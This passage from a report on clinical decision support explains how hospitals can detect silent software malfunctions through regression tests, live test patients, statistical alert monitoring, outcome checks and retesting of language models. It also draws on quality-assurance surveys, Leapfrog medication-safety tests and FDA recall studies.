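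The kidney trial accidentally created something close to a silent malfunction. It randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same doctor could see alerts for some patients with kidney injury but not others. If doctors had begun to treat a missing alert as reassurance, patients without alerts should have done worse than similar patients before the trial. Wilson and colleagues report that the risks were broadly similar before and during the trial.

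This is mild evidence that the missing alerts did no harm, but the test was easy. Before the study began, staff had attended sessions about it and the alert, so they probably knew that some patients would have no alert. The alert also did not improve outcomes when it appeared, so patients had little to lose when it was missing. The same experiment with a valuable alert would be more informative, but researchers would have to withhold a warning they knew was useful. Penn's ethics board at first rejected Strom's trial for a similar reason. Its members were so sure the near-block would work that they thought it unethical to give the control group anything less.

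## Statistical monitoring that detects malfunctions without relying on users

Penda's managers visited clinics, watched officers use their advice tool, and learned that it had become too slow. Few hospitals can do that for every rule and score they run, so most need checks that find faults without relying on complaints. Staff can use regression tests and live test cases to check whether the software gives the right answer for an invented patient, and they can track alert counts and accuracy measures to detect changes across real patients.

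### Invented patients

In a regression test, staff run invented patients through the software after every change and compare the results with answers written in advance. Each rule needs at least one patient who should trigger it and one who should not. For the Brigham's lead-test reminder, these could be a two-year-old with no test on record and another who was tested last month. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* recommends repeating the tests for every existing rule, not only the one that someone meant to edit, and having an analyst who did not build the rule run them. Retesting every rule would have exposed the lead fault on the day it began.

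Repeating thousands of tests is practical if a computer runs them. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes automated tests at a Dallas medical centre with a commercial record system. Staff were building an alert to make emergency nurses check whether a patient with a suspected stroke could swallow before giving a drug by mouth. They wrote the alert's intended behaviour as tables of tests before they built it. One test showed that the alert would stay quiet for only two hours after a nurse had dealt with it, instead of the intended 24. All 6,126 of the centre's checks ran in under three minutes.

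These tests compared the alert's stored settings with its specification, so they could find only differences between the two. A test of this kind should have caught the two stray conditions in the lead rule, because they were not in the specification. It would have missed the amiodarone fault, because the rule still checked for drug code 40, as specified, after amiodarone's code had changed.

A specification can also be wrong from the start. When the Dallas team ran the swallowing alert silently on live data, it did not fire for many patients who should have triggered it. The specification covered only scheduled oral drugs, but emergency doctors often ordered oral drugs "as needed". Earlier testing had not caught this because the tests contained the same mistake.

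Writing good test patients takes time. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* suggests that software could save some of this work by generating them from each rule's logic. These tests would catch later damage to a rule, but not a mistake in its original logic. For example, if a rule wrongly counts timolol eye drops as heart treatment, the software would generate a patient on eye drops, and the test would pass when no reminder appeared.

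How staff enter a test patient also affects whether the test detects a malfunction. In *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, researchers recreated 40 patients in a separate copy of the record system by typing their details into the ordinary screens. At the Brigham, a test patient saved before November 2009 would have kept amiodarone's old code and passed every test for years. To detect the malfunction, staff would have had to enter a new patient under the new code, with a start date for the drug more than a year in the past.

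### Test cases in the live system

Wright, Aaron and Sittig (2017) point out in *Testing electronic health records in the “production” environment* that many organisations test only in a separate copy of the record system, which often differs from the one clinicians use. A rule can pass in the copy and then fail in the live system because someone transferred it incorrectly. A live test case is an invented patient in the real system. A program sends this patient through the system on a schedule, perhaps every night.

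The schedule is important because some faults begin without any change that would prompt a regression test. The Brigham's drug classification service failed after a server reboot, although nobody had changed the aspirin rule. A nightly check of a test patient with heart disease who was already taking aspirin would have revealed the false reminder within a day.

A test case in the live system must follow the same route as a real patient's case. Typing a test patient's details into the QRISK2 calculator would have missed the error, because only the pre-filled form gave wrong scores. To detect the lost orders in Spokane, a test had to check that the order reached the radiology department, because the doctor's screen reported success. Staff must also keep test patients out of real appointment lists and statistics, without using a label that makes the software treat them differently.

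Scheduled cases can also measure how long the software takes to answer. Rubins, Wright and colleagues, in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring*, note that hospitals generally don't monitor response time, although more systems now depend on outside web services. A warning that arrives after the doctor has signed the order may still appear in the daily count as a normal alert.

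Fictitious test patients reveal faults only in situations that someone thought to test. Before the varenicline nasal spray existed, nobody would have created a test patient who smoked and used the spray for dry eyes. To find unexpected faults, a hospital has to examine data from real patients.

### Counting alerts

The simplest measure is how often each alert appears. A control chart plots the daily count over time, with limits based on its normal variation. If alerts appear independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of its average. Staff often set the limits three standard deviations above and below the average, so that chance alone rarely puts a count outside them.

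Over the whole amiodarone fault, the reminder appeared an average of about 20 times a day when it should have appeared about 28 times. Suppose, for now, that the count dropped from 28 to 20 overnight. The square root of 28 is 5.3, so the chart's lower limit would be 28 − (3 × 5.3), or about 12. With an average of 20, the count would fall to 12 or lower about once in 26 days, so the chart might take a month to detect the loss of more than a quarter of the reminders.

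A cumulative sum adds up small shortfalls that a daily limit ignores. If *x* is the day's count, the monitor updates its total *S* each day as follows:

S = max(0, S + 23.8 − x)

The reference value of 23.8 lies between the normal rate and the faulty one. On a typical normal day, *x* is 28, so the total falls by 4.2, but never below zero. On a typical faulty day, *x* is 20, so the total rises by 3.8. If the monitor signals when the total exceeds 20, exactly 20 reminders a day would trigger it on the sixth day, when the total rises from 19.0 to 22.8. With chance variation, the average delay is also about six days. The cumulative sum detects the drop sooner than the daily limit without giving more false alarms, since either method would give one only about once in five years or longer.

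The example makes monitoring look easier than it was. It leaves out the fact that far fewer reminders appeared at weekends and that reminders grew over the years. It also assumes that reminders are independent, although one patient could generate several in a single visit, which makes real counts vary more. The expected rate of 28 comes from a model fitted partly to data from after the repair, which nobody would have had during the fault.

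The biggest simplification is the assumption that the count dropped overnight. The real rule lost no reminders in its first year. If the 9,774 missing reminders all fell in the remaining 27 months, the average shortfall in that period was about 12 a day. If the daily count declined in a straight line from 28 to about 4, it would have taken nearly five months to reach 23.8, and until then the cumulative sum would have tended to return to zero. Without chance variation, the alarm would have sounded about six months into the decline. With chance variation, a run of low days would probably have set it off after about four months, but low days would also have triggered the simple daily limit after about six. The cumulative sum therefore loses much of its advantage over the daily limit when a fault develops slowly.

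Even so, an alarm 16 months after the code changed would have come almost two years before Wright's demonstration. Counting new prescriptions for each drug code that a rule used could have revealed the problem even sooner, because the count for code 40 would have fallen to zero in November 2009, while the number of reminders was still normal.

### Tests on old records

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) applied control charts to a whole collection of alerts at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon. The collection contained 226 rules, with a total of 8,300 months of alert activity over five years. One researcher inspected a graph of every rule and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. The team then searched edit records and work logs, and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinicians. Four of the 21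 were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained.

Neither users nor analysts had previously identified any of the four faults. One alert made doctors use a standard set of orders for the blood thinner enoxaparin, and it depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, pharmacy staff replaced the dummy entry with the real drug, and the alert went from at least 60 appearances a month to fewer than ten. It never stopped completely, because some doctors had saved the dummy entry as a favourite. Another alert prompted staff to record the height of patients with blood cancers, which they need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped because the record system no longer used the department entry it was tied to. A flu vaccine reminder stayed off for two seasons, and an edit that should have made a heart-drug reminder appear less often at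 least doubled its frequency.

The control charts suited only 154 of the rules, because the others, including the flu reminder, had no stable period to serve as a baseline. A chart flagged a rule if its data showed any of four patterns: one point more than three standard deviations from the average, two out of three points more than two standard deviations away on the same side, eight points in a row on one side of the average, or six in a row rising or falling. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suitable rules that had looked abnormal on visual inspection, and another 44 that had not.

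Kassakian's team therefore reports a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29% (18 of 62), both measured against one person's reading of the graphs. Only three of the 62 flagged rules (5%) were confirmed malfunctions. The true share is probably higher, possibly much higher, because another eight were among the unexplained cases and the team did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal. The study can't show how much higher.

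In the published results for each rule, 11 of the 18 rules were flagged only by the test for eight points in a row on one side, and none of those 11 had a confirmed malfunction. Each of the three confirmed faults was flagged by at least one of the first two tests. Three confirmed faults are too few to justify dropping the eight-in-a-row test, which is one of the tests best suited to detecting a slow decline like the amiodarone fault.

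The charts covered the whole five years at once, an advantage live monitoring would not have. However, their average included the faulty period, which pulls the baseline towards the fault and makes it harder to detect. The study does not report how many days each chart would have taken to signal. Fast detection matters for repair as well as for patients. The record system overwrote old versions of a rule when someone edited it, and the team was often trying to explain a change from three to five years earlier. Kassakian and colleagues think the nine unexplained cases would have been much easier to resolve in near real time.

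Slow faults remain hard to detect even with more elaborate statistics. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six methods on four Brigham alerts with known faults. Five methods detected the abrupt loss of lead reminders and a fault in a pneumococcal vaccine alert. The abstract lists only the sixth method, which is based on medians, as detecting the amiodarone fault. It gives no false alarm rates or detection delays, and a method can find any known fault if it raises enough alarms.

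Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, did measure the trade-off between delay and false alarms. They used 14 rules from a teaching hospital, with 22 known changes over about five years. Their method first removes the weekly pattern, so that an ordinary Saturday does not look like a fault. It then takes the last 14 days and asks, for each possible day of change, how much better two averages fit the data than one. The score is the largest improvement in fit:

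score = maximum over *c* of [log-likelihood with a change on day *c* − log-likelihood with no change]

A hospital would investigate when the score passed a chosen threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the method took 0.32 days to detect a known change, compared with 0.62 for an older method and 1.88 for random scores. These delays look very short because the average includes thresholds low enough to raise an alarm on most normal days. At a more realistic threshold, with false alarms on 1% of each rule's normal days, a hospital with 200 rules would still get about two false alarms a day.

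The method did much worse with small changes. In simulations, the researchers multiplied real counts by a fixed factor halfway through a 240-day period. The average detection delay was 0.57 days when they halved the counts, compared with 2.36 for random scores, and 1.89 days when they cut the counts by a sixth, compared with 2.19. Even a sudden loss of one in six of a rule's reminders could therefore go undetected for some time.

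A 14-day window is also poor at detecting gradual faults, because a monitor that keeps adjusting to the latest counts will also adjust to a slow fault. In the straight-line version of the amiodarone decline, the daily count falls by only 0.4 over two weeks. Liu and colleagues chose a short window because alert counts drift for ordinary reasons, such as changes in a hospital's patients, and they object that cumulative sums need a fixed reference value. Running a short-window method alongside a yearly comparison with a fixed baseline would cover both sudden and gradual faults, but it would produce more false alarms.

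Counts also say nothing about a rule that was wrong on its first day, because the faulty rate becomes the baseline.

### Comparing the software with what happened to patients

The most direct check compares the software's output with patients' outcomes. For a reminder, the hospital can count the lapses it is meant to prevent, such as amiodarone patients going more than a year without a thyroid test. For a score, the hospital can check how many patients rated high-risk became ill and how many ill patients had low scores. The table applies all four checks to the faults described earlier and to the hypothetical drifting score.

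| Fault | Regression tests | Live test cases | Alert counts | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone's code changed | Found, if the test patient has the new code | Found, on the same condition | Found after more than a year | Found gradually, as overdue tests accumulate |
| Someone edited the lead rule by mistake | Found at once, if staff retest every rule | Found by the next scheduled run | Found within days | Found later, as untested children accumulate |
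| QRISK2 misread patients' codes | Found, if the record fills in the form | Found, on the same condition | Missed, because scores kept appearing | Hardly useful, because the score predicts ten years ahead |
| A deterioration score drifts | Missed | Missed | Found only if the number of alerts changes | Found after months |

The last two columns matter more for machine learning models, which may have no written rule to compare with a specification. The studies by Kassakian, Ray and Liu all used rule-based alerts, so their results don't show how well the same methods would work for a model. Hospitals can monitor a model's input data, its scores and the accuracy of those scores.

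Input checks detect malfunctions fastest. Suppose the laboratory renames its test for lactate, a substance that rises in severe illness, and the deterioration model substitutes an average value for the missing results, so every patient still gets a score. A monitor that tracks missing results would show the share of patients with a lactate value falling to zero that day. Input checks can also catch weights that arrive in the wrong unit, but not a change in what the data mean. For example, if the hospital admits more transplant patients whose drugs mask a fever, the model misjudges them because their temperatures look normal.

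Output checks track changes in the tool's scores, such as the share of patients above the alert threshold. They can be run without outcome data, but an overall figure can hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose a CT tool normally flags 15% of 1,500 head scans a month, or 225. A new scanner is then used for a tenth of the scans, and the tool flags only 3% of those. The total falls to about 207, which is 1.3 standard deviations below normal and would not trigger an alarm. For the new scanner alone, the tool flags 4 or 5 scans instead of the usual 22 or 23, a drop of about four standard deviations. Staff should therefore monitor each scanner separately, and perhaps each ward or patient group, although every additional chart can produce false alarms.

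A shift in outputs may also be correct, as many of the additional sepsis alerts in early 2020 may have been. An output monitor would have correctly flagged the increase, but the hospital could not have determined from that signal alone whether to repair the model or call in more nurses.

### Late and misleading outcomes

To tell those cases apart, the hospital needs to know what happened to the patients, and that information comes slowly. Suppose a hospital has 20 cases of sepsis a month and its model normally catches 60% of them. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the model catches 10 a month instead of 12, a difference well within chance. The hospital would need about 216 cases, or nearly 11 months, before a drop of that size reached a limit of three standard deviations. A cumulative sum would use the cases more efficiently, but the hospital would still have to wait for them to occur. In breast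 screening the wait is longer, because a missed cancer may come to light only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next appointment.

The outcome in the record may also depend on the software the hospital is checking. The usual standard for a CT tool is the radiologist's report. If the tool's 3% probability of a bleed reassures the radiologist and both miss the bleed, the radiologist reports a normal scan and the monitor counts the tool as correct. Automation bias thus makes a failing tool look accurate. A radiologist who rereads a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's results would give a fairer standard, though the sample has to include scans the tool marked as clear.

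Treatment causes the opposite error, as Poursoltan and colleagues warned. Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so its true positive predictive value is 30% and its sensitivity is 60%. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 60 from deteriorating. The records then show that 30 flagged patients and 40 unflagged patients deteriorated, so the measured positive predictive value is 15% and the measured sensitivity is 43% (30 of 70). The model appears less accurate as staff prevent more of the deterioration it predicts. If developers retrain it on these records, it may rate patients like those who were saved as low risk.

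Counting urgent treatment as a bad outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the alert itself can prompt the treatment. If a doctor orders antibiotics because of a sepsis alert, the monitor may count that order as evidence of sepsis. A shadow run avoids both distortions, since clinicians can't react to scores they don't see. It works well before launch, but once clinicians depend on the model, the hospital would have to hide alerts that might save lives. Hiding a small random share of alerts would give the least distorted measure of accuracy, but an ethics board would be right to ask whether it was worth the risk.

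Hospitals can get partial answers without hiding the model's output from staff. They can rerun the model on a fixed set of patients from before it was installed, whose outcomes it could not have influenced. A different score for the same patient would show that the software has changed. This test cannot detect drift caused by new kinds of patient, because the set stays the same. If accuracy has fallen, staff could also compare patients who received a prompt response with those who did not. If it fell only among those treated quickly, successful treatment is the likelier explanation, although clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

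### Language models

Language models are harder to monitor because their supplier can replace the model without any change at the hospital, and because their output is text that a program can't simply count. Goh and colleagues found that the advice for the same patient shifted between versions from immediate referral to a stress test within days. The answers would have been fluent and complete both before and after the shift, and a hospital that retests only after its own changes would have had no reason to check them.

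Staff can detect such a shift by sending the model a fixed set of written cases every week and after each known update. They should check which answers changed as well as the total score. If an update corrects 10 of a model's errors and introduces 14 new ones, its score on 200 cases falls only from 180 to 176, but the hospital has a serious problem if most of the new errors concern chest pain. Staff also need to run each case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

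Experts cannot read every answer, so a hospital may use a second language model to grade them. This makes frequent testing practical, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Clinicians should grade a random sample themselves, including answers the second model rated acceptable.

Live use also produces some signals that can be counted, such as the share of Penda's visits with an initial red response. That share fell, which may mean that officers were learning, but it would also fall if the model had become worse at detecting danger. To distinguish the two, Penda could run the same old visit records through the model at the start and end of the study. If the model marked the same records red both times, the share fell because the officers' notes had changed.

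### False alarms for the monitoring staff

One objection to these monitors is that they will overwhelm their users with alerts, as decision support overwhelms doctors, and the arithmetic supports it. If counts are normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations give a false signal about once every 370 days for each rule. A hospital with 200 rules would therefore get almost 200 false signals a year. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that such a hospital has one or two malfunctions a year from ordinary operations. Even if the monitor caught every one, only about 1% of its signals would be correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example of drug alerts.

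A monitor can reduce false alarms more than a drug alert can, because its signal is less urgent. A doctor needs a drug warning before signing the order, but two extra days matter little for a fault that might otherwise last three years. In the amiodarone example, raising the cumulative sum's threshold from 20 to 30 would delay the signal for a sudden drop from the sixth day to the eighth. If the counts varied only by chance, it would also make false alarms at least 20 times rarer. Across 200 rules that fire as often as that one, the hospital could expect at most about two false alarms a year, instead of up to 40. Real counts also vary for other reasons, so staff should choose the threshold by running the monitor on several years of their own records.

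The threshold should also depend on how much harm a fault could do. A missing warning about a dangerous chemotherapy dose justifies more false alarms than a missing flu reminder. Staff can make the monitor more sensitive to drops in alert volume than to rises, because users usually report a flood of alerts but seldom report missing ones. They can also adjust it for holidays, new clinics and planned rule changes. An alarm can be useful even when the software has not malfunctioned. The surge in isolation alerts that Al Wahsh and colleagues traced to a change in masking policy involved no software error, but the alert still needed attention.

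Signals should go to the analysts who maintain the rules. Each rule should have a named person responsible for it and a deputy to cover absences. The analyst who normally switched on the Portland flu reminder was away in both seasons. At the Dallas centre, a failed regression test in the live system automatically opens an incident for someone to investigate. If one drug database fails and 30 rules change at once, the analysts should receive one incident rather than 30. Ward staff don't need to see unconfirmed signals, but they must hear quickly about a confirmed loss of warnings.

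The monitor can also fail silently. If its data feed stops, it raises no alarms, and an analyst may assume that nothing is wrong. The monitor should therefore send a short report every day, even when it finds nothing, stating how many rules and alerts it examined. A separate system should raise an alarm if the report doesn't arrive.

A monitor that produces a report every day may still fail to detect faults. Staff can test whether it detects them by altering a copy of the data, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulations. For example, staff could remove 30% of one rule's alerts and record how long the monitor takes to signal, then repeat the test with a slow decline. The tests should include rules that rarely fire, since the monitor is likely to be worst at detecting faults in those.

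Analysts should also check some rules that monitoring has not flagged, comparing their alerts with patients' charts. If they check 60 randomly chosen rules thoroughly and find no fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one rule in 20 is faulty, because if one in 20 were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in 60 would be only about 5% (0.95^60). A hospital with 200 rules could still have several faulty ones.

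## Audits and surveys of hospital quality assurance

A statistical monitor can detect a broken rule, but someone then has to investigate the signal, switch the rule off if necessary and decide when it is safe to use again. Radiotherapy departments have organised such work for decades, because staff cannot see or hear when a machine delivers slightly the wrong dose of radiation. Surveys and audits suggest that hospitals are much less systematic about decision support.

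### Radiotherapy as a model

A linear accelerator, which produces the radiation beam, goes through three sets of tests. After installation, acceptance tests check that it meets the specification in the contract. Medical physicists, the scientists responsible for the equipment, then commission it by measuring the beam in detail and recording the results as a baseline. Staff then repeat some of the measurements daily, monthly and yearly. American guidance allows the daily output to differ from the baseline by up to 3%. A larger difference prompts an investigation, and after a major repair, staff don't treat patients with the machine until a physicist has repeated the relevant measurements.

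*Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* (Mahadevaiah et al., 2020) applies the same stages to decision support. The vendor usually writes the acceptance tests, hospital staff attend them, and the hospital pays only when the software passes. Staff feed it incomplete and incorrect data, which should produce an error message instead of a recommendation. They also run a small set of real cases through it and compare its accuracy with the vendor's claim.

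Testing on a small set of scans often fails to reveal that a tool performs worse than claimed. Suppose a vendor claims that its CT tool detects 90% of bleeds, but at one hospital it detects only 80%, missing twice as many as claimed. With 50 scans that show a bleed, a standard statistical test would reject the claim if the tool missed ten or more, so the tool would pass about 44% of the time. With 200 such scans, it would almost never pass. Passing a small test means only that the hospital found no clear evidence against the vendor's claim.

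Commissioning adapts the software to the hospital. Staff check that its codes match those in the local record system, since mismatched codes caused the QRISK2 calculator's errors. They test it on the records of past local patients, including rare and difficult cases, and enter deliberate mistakes to see how it responds. They can then run it alongside normal care. If a hospital does 1,500 head scans a month and one in 20 shows a bleed, it would collect 200 scans with bleeds in less than three months.

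Regulatory clearance does not replace this local work. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the US to a registered prospective trial. Lunde found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the cleared devices.

A full cycle of quality assurance has eight steps, and the cases described earlier show why each one matters:

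| Step | What the hospital does | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Tests the software on its own past patients | Epic's original sepsis model flagged only a third of Michigan's sepsis cases |
| Shadow run | Runs it on live data with the output hidden | In Dallas, this showed that the swallowing alert ignored "as needed" drugs |
| Approval | Decides who will use it, for what, and who is responsible for it | Mayo sent isolation alerts to nurses who thought them someone else's job |
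| Notice of changes | Makes other teams and the vendor announce new codes, devices and versions | Nobody updated the amiodarone rule when the drug's code changed |
| Periodic retesting | Repeats the validation on a schedule and after updates | The Brigham's lead reminder was faulty for 850 days |
| Incident review | Preserves the evidence and looks for the cause | The Brigham needed backup tapes to learn how the lead rule had changed |
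| Suspension | Switches the software off and tells its users | False aspirin reminders continued for 19 days while staff looked for the cause |
| Return to service | Repeats the tests and finds the patients affected | Spokane's hidden queue still held 522 orders after Cerner's repairs |

Mahadevaiah and colleagues would base the retesting schedule on how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do. Staff would check often for common or dangerous faults and seldom for the rest. A rare but dangerous fault could easily occur between two tests, so it needs a safeguard in the procedure itself, such as a pharmacist who checks every chemotherapy dose whatever the software recommends.

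The comparison with radiotherapy is limited because a CT tool is harder to check than a beam. A physicist can measure a beam in minutes with a calibrated instrument, but measuring a CT tool's accuracy requires someone to establish what each scan shows and average the results over many patients. A fixed set of scans cannot reveal changes in the hospital's patients, so Mahadevaiah and colleagues also recommend repeating the commissioning tests on recent local cases, preferably continuously. Software that keeps learning from its users is even harder to test because it may have changed again by the time staff finish.

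### What hospitals report doing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* includes a survey, conducted ten years ago, of American chief medical information officers, who are responsible for clinical software. The survey was emailed to a mailing list, and most of the 29 officers who replied had little confidence in their own checks. Twenty-seven had seen malfunctions at their organisations, and 11 reported four or more a year. Upgrades to the record system and changes to codes or data fields were the most common contributing factors, each named by 18 officers.

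Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the 29 officers (83%), and 14 officers had noticed one while using the system themselves. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and six through reports on the software's performance. The 83% slightly understates how much hospitals relied on users, because two of the officers had never had a malfunction to find. Among the other 27, the share was 89%.

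None of the officers was totally confident that their organisation would catch every malfunction before it reached users, but total confidence is an extreme standard, and even at a well-run hospital an officer might reasonably lack it. It is more worrying that 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident, while nine were somewhat or very confident.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Members of the mailing list chose whether to take part, and those who had recently dealt with a malfunction were probably more likely to reply. The officers could count only the malfunctions they knew about, so a hospital that did little testing might have reported few.

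A much larger survey, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), covers predictive models such as deterioration scores. It uses 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. About a quarter of hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they had not checked locally. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have checked, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more exposed to a model that works badly for them.

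Those percentages probably overstate hospitals' quality assurance. A hospital that tested one model before installation and never checked it again could truthfully report a local evaluation, even though performance drift begins after installation.

Safety staff may not know whether their AI tools are making mistakes. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates safety problems, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and ECRI published it as part of an appeal for incident reports.

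### How errors come to light in Sydney

Hospitals that depend on users to report faults need to know what share of the faults users notice. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinicians and 10 people who worked on the record system at three Sydney hospitals, all using the same commercial system. The interviews covered system-related errors, which would be unlikely or impossible with paper charts, such as choosing the wrong dose from a drop-down list. This category is broader than silent malfunctions, but the two are similarly hard to detect.

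Front-line staff found most of the known errors. Pharmacists noticed them when they reviewed prescriptions, and nurses when they checked an order before giving a drug. Nurses had the harder task because they had to work out from the system's record what the doctor had meant to prescribe. Members of the informatics team said they depended on staff to report errors. One of them, a pharmacist, told the researchers that "you don't have anything that can alert you".

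The team ran its own reports to see whether a problem recurred across a hospital, including a monthly report of pharmacists' interventions that mentioned the record system. Testing also exposed errors by chance. For example, a project team building a new cancer module discovered that chemotherapy prescriptions did not display all the parts of an order.

The interviews can't show how many errors everyone missed, but Kinlay and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 493 system-related errors at two hospitals, only 13% of which staff had detected before the study. A hospital that counted only reported errors would therefore have missed most of them. Many of the undetected errors may have been trivial, and staff are presumably better at noticing dangerous ones, but both assumptions need checking.

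Fixing the system can also cause problems. When the Sydney teams redesigned it to prevent an error, they often added an alert, such as one that appears when a doctor prescribes a second anticoagulant. Each alert may be justified, but together they add to alert fatigue. Staff also said that changes to the system produced new kinds of error.

### A test that hospitals can fail

Surveys and interviews depend on what people know and are willing to report. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of American hospitals, instead gives hospitals a practical test. Hospitals download a set of test patients and drug orders, enter them in their own ordering system and report which alerts appeared (Leapfrog Group, 2026). The score is the percentage of correct alerts. The test's designers based the orders on real incidents in which patients had suffered serious harm or died, according to *Association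 of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*.

David Classen's team analysed ten years of results in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020). The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, when the typical system still gave no warning for about a third of the dangerous orders. Hospitals averaged 86% that year on basic checks, such as those for allergies, but 46% on advanced checks, which also require the patient's laboratory results or diagnoses.

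To meet Leapfrog's standard, a hospital must have prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer, and its system must warn about at least 60% of the serious errors in Leapfrog's test (Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2024)). In 2018, 66% of hospitals met the standard. TechTarget reports that 90% did by 2025. This is progress, but a hospital can still meet the standard while its software misses two in five of the test errors.

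The test is a better measure of how well a hospital has set up its alerts than of whether they still work. A hospital that scores 80% could lose a quarter of its alerts the following week and still pass. If it takes the test once a year, a fault that starts at a random time will have lasted six months on average by the next test. Staff also enter the orders themselves and know the result will be public, so they may adjust the system to suit the test. Leapfrog Group limits this somewhat by updating the scenarios.

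Classen's team cites a 2013 study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five-point increase in their score. The alerts are unlikely to explain all of that difference, because a hospital that improved by 25 points would then prevent 20 injuries per 100 admissions, which is hard to believe. Hospitals that score well probably also have more pharmacists and better procedures. The score counts alerts that appear, whether or not doctors follow them.

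### What recalls can show

Public recall records offer another kind of audit for commercial AI devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that American regulations define a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. Companies usually recall products voluntarily. Because a correction counts as a recall, hospitals may go on using a recalled device once its maker has fixed the software.

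In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 108 were still unresolved. Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 (43%) within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's usual clearance process, which does not require prospective testing in people, may overlook early failures.

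The 43% figure could mislead because it counts recalls rather than devices, and a few devices had many recalls each. It also includes products cleared so recently that only an early recall was possible. The study's survival analysis, which counts each device once and accounts for recent clearances, still supports the conclusion. In that analysis, an estimated 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five years, so about two fifths of first recalls in the five years come in the first year.

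Devices tested less thoroughly before clearance may be more prone to recall, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after adjustment for other device characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

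A recall requires someone to find and report the fault, so many recalls may be a sign of a diligent company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early. Large companies may also have more customers to report problems and more staff to investigate them.

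Recalls seem to depend less on public safety reports than one might expect. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and the FDA's database of malfunctions and injuries, but found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some entries may exist under a different product name, but companies probably found many of the faults themselves or heard about them privately. A hospital that watched only these public sources would have had no warning about those devices.

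Most of the malfunctions described so far could never have led to a recall. The amiodarone and lead rules belonged to one hospital, so there was no product for a manufacturer to correct. A company can also repair its software in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count those repairs. Standalone software, the type of product that most resembles decision support, had the lowest recall rate in the data from Ren and colleagues, at 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for products that combined software with a device. Software alone may be safer, or its faults may be harder to notice or easier to repair without a recall.

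### Learning from individual failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to prevent similar ones. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, September 2026) proposed the same kind of meeting for clinical AI. Monitoring can show that a model has become less accurate, but it rarely explains why a particular patient nearly received the wrong drug.

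Under the proposal, the clinician who notices a problem records the tool's input and output, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators then add the model's version, the audit logs and any similar events. A panel classifies the case by its trigger, failure mechanism, effect on care and corrective action, and makes one person responsible for that action. The panel doesn't have to choose between blaming the software and blaming the clinician.

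In one of the five example cases, an AI system recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an older patient who takes warfarin and has a suspected urinary infection. The trigger is the choice of antibiotic for someone on warfarin, and the mechanism is the system's failure to recognise the familiar interaction between the two drugs. The proposed remedies are a fixed-rule interaction check, a suggestion of other antibiotics, a prompt to monitor clotting and a pharmacist's review.

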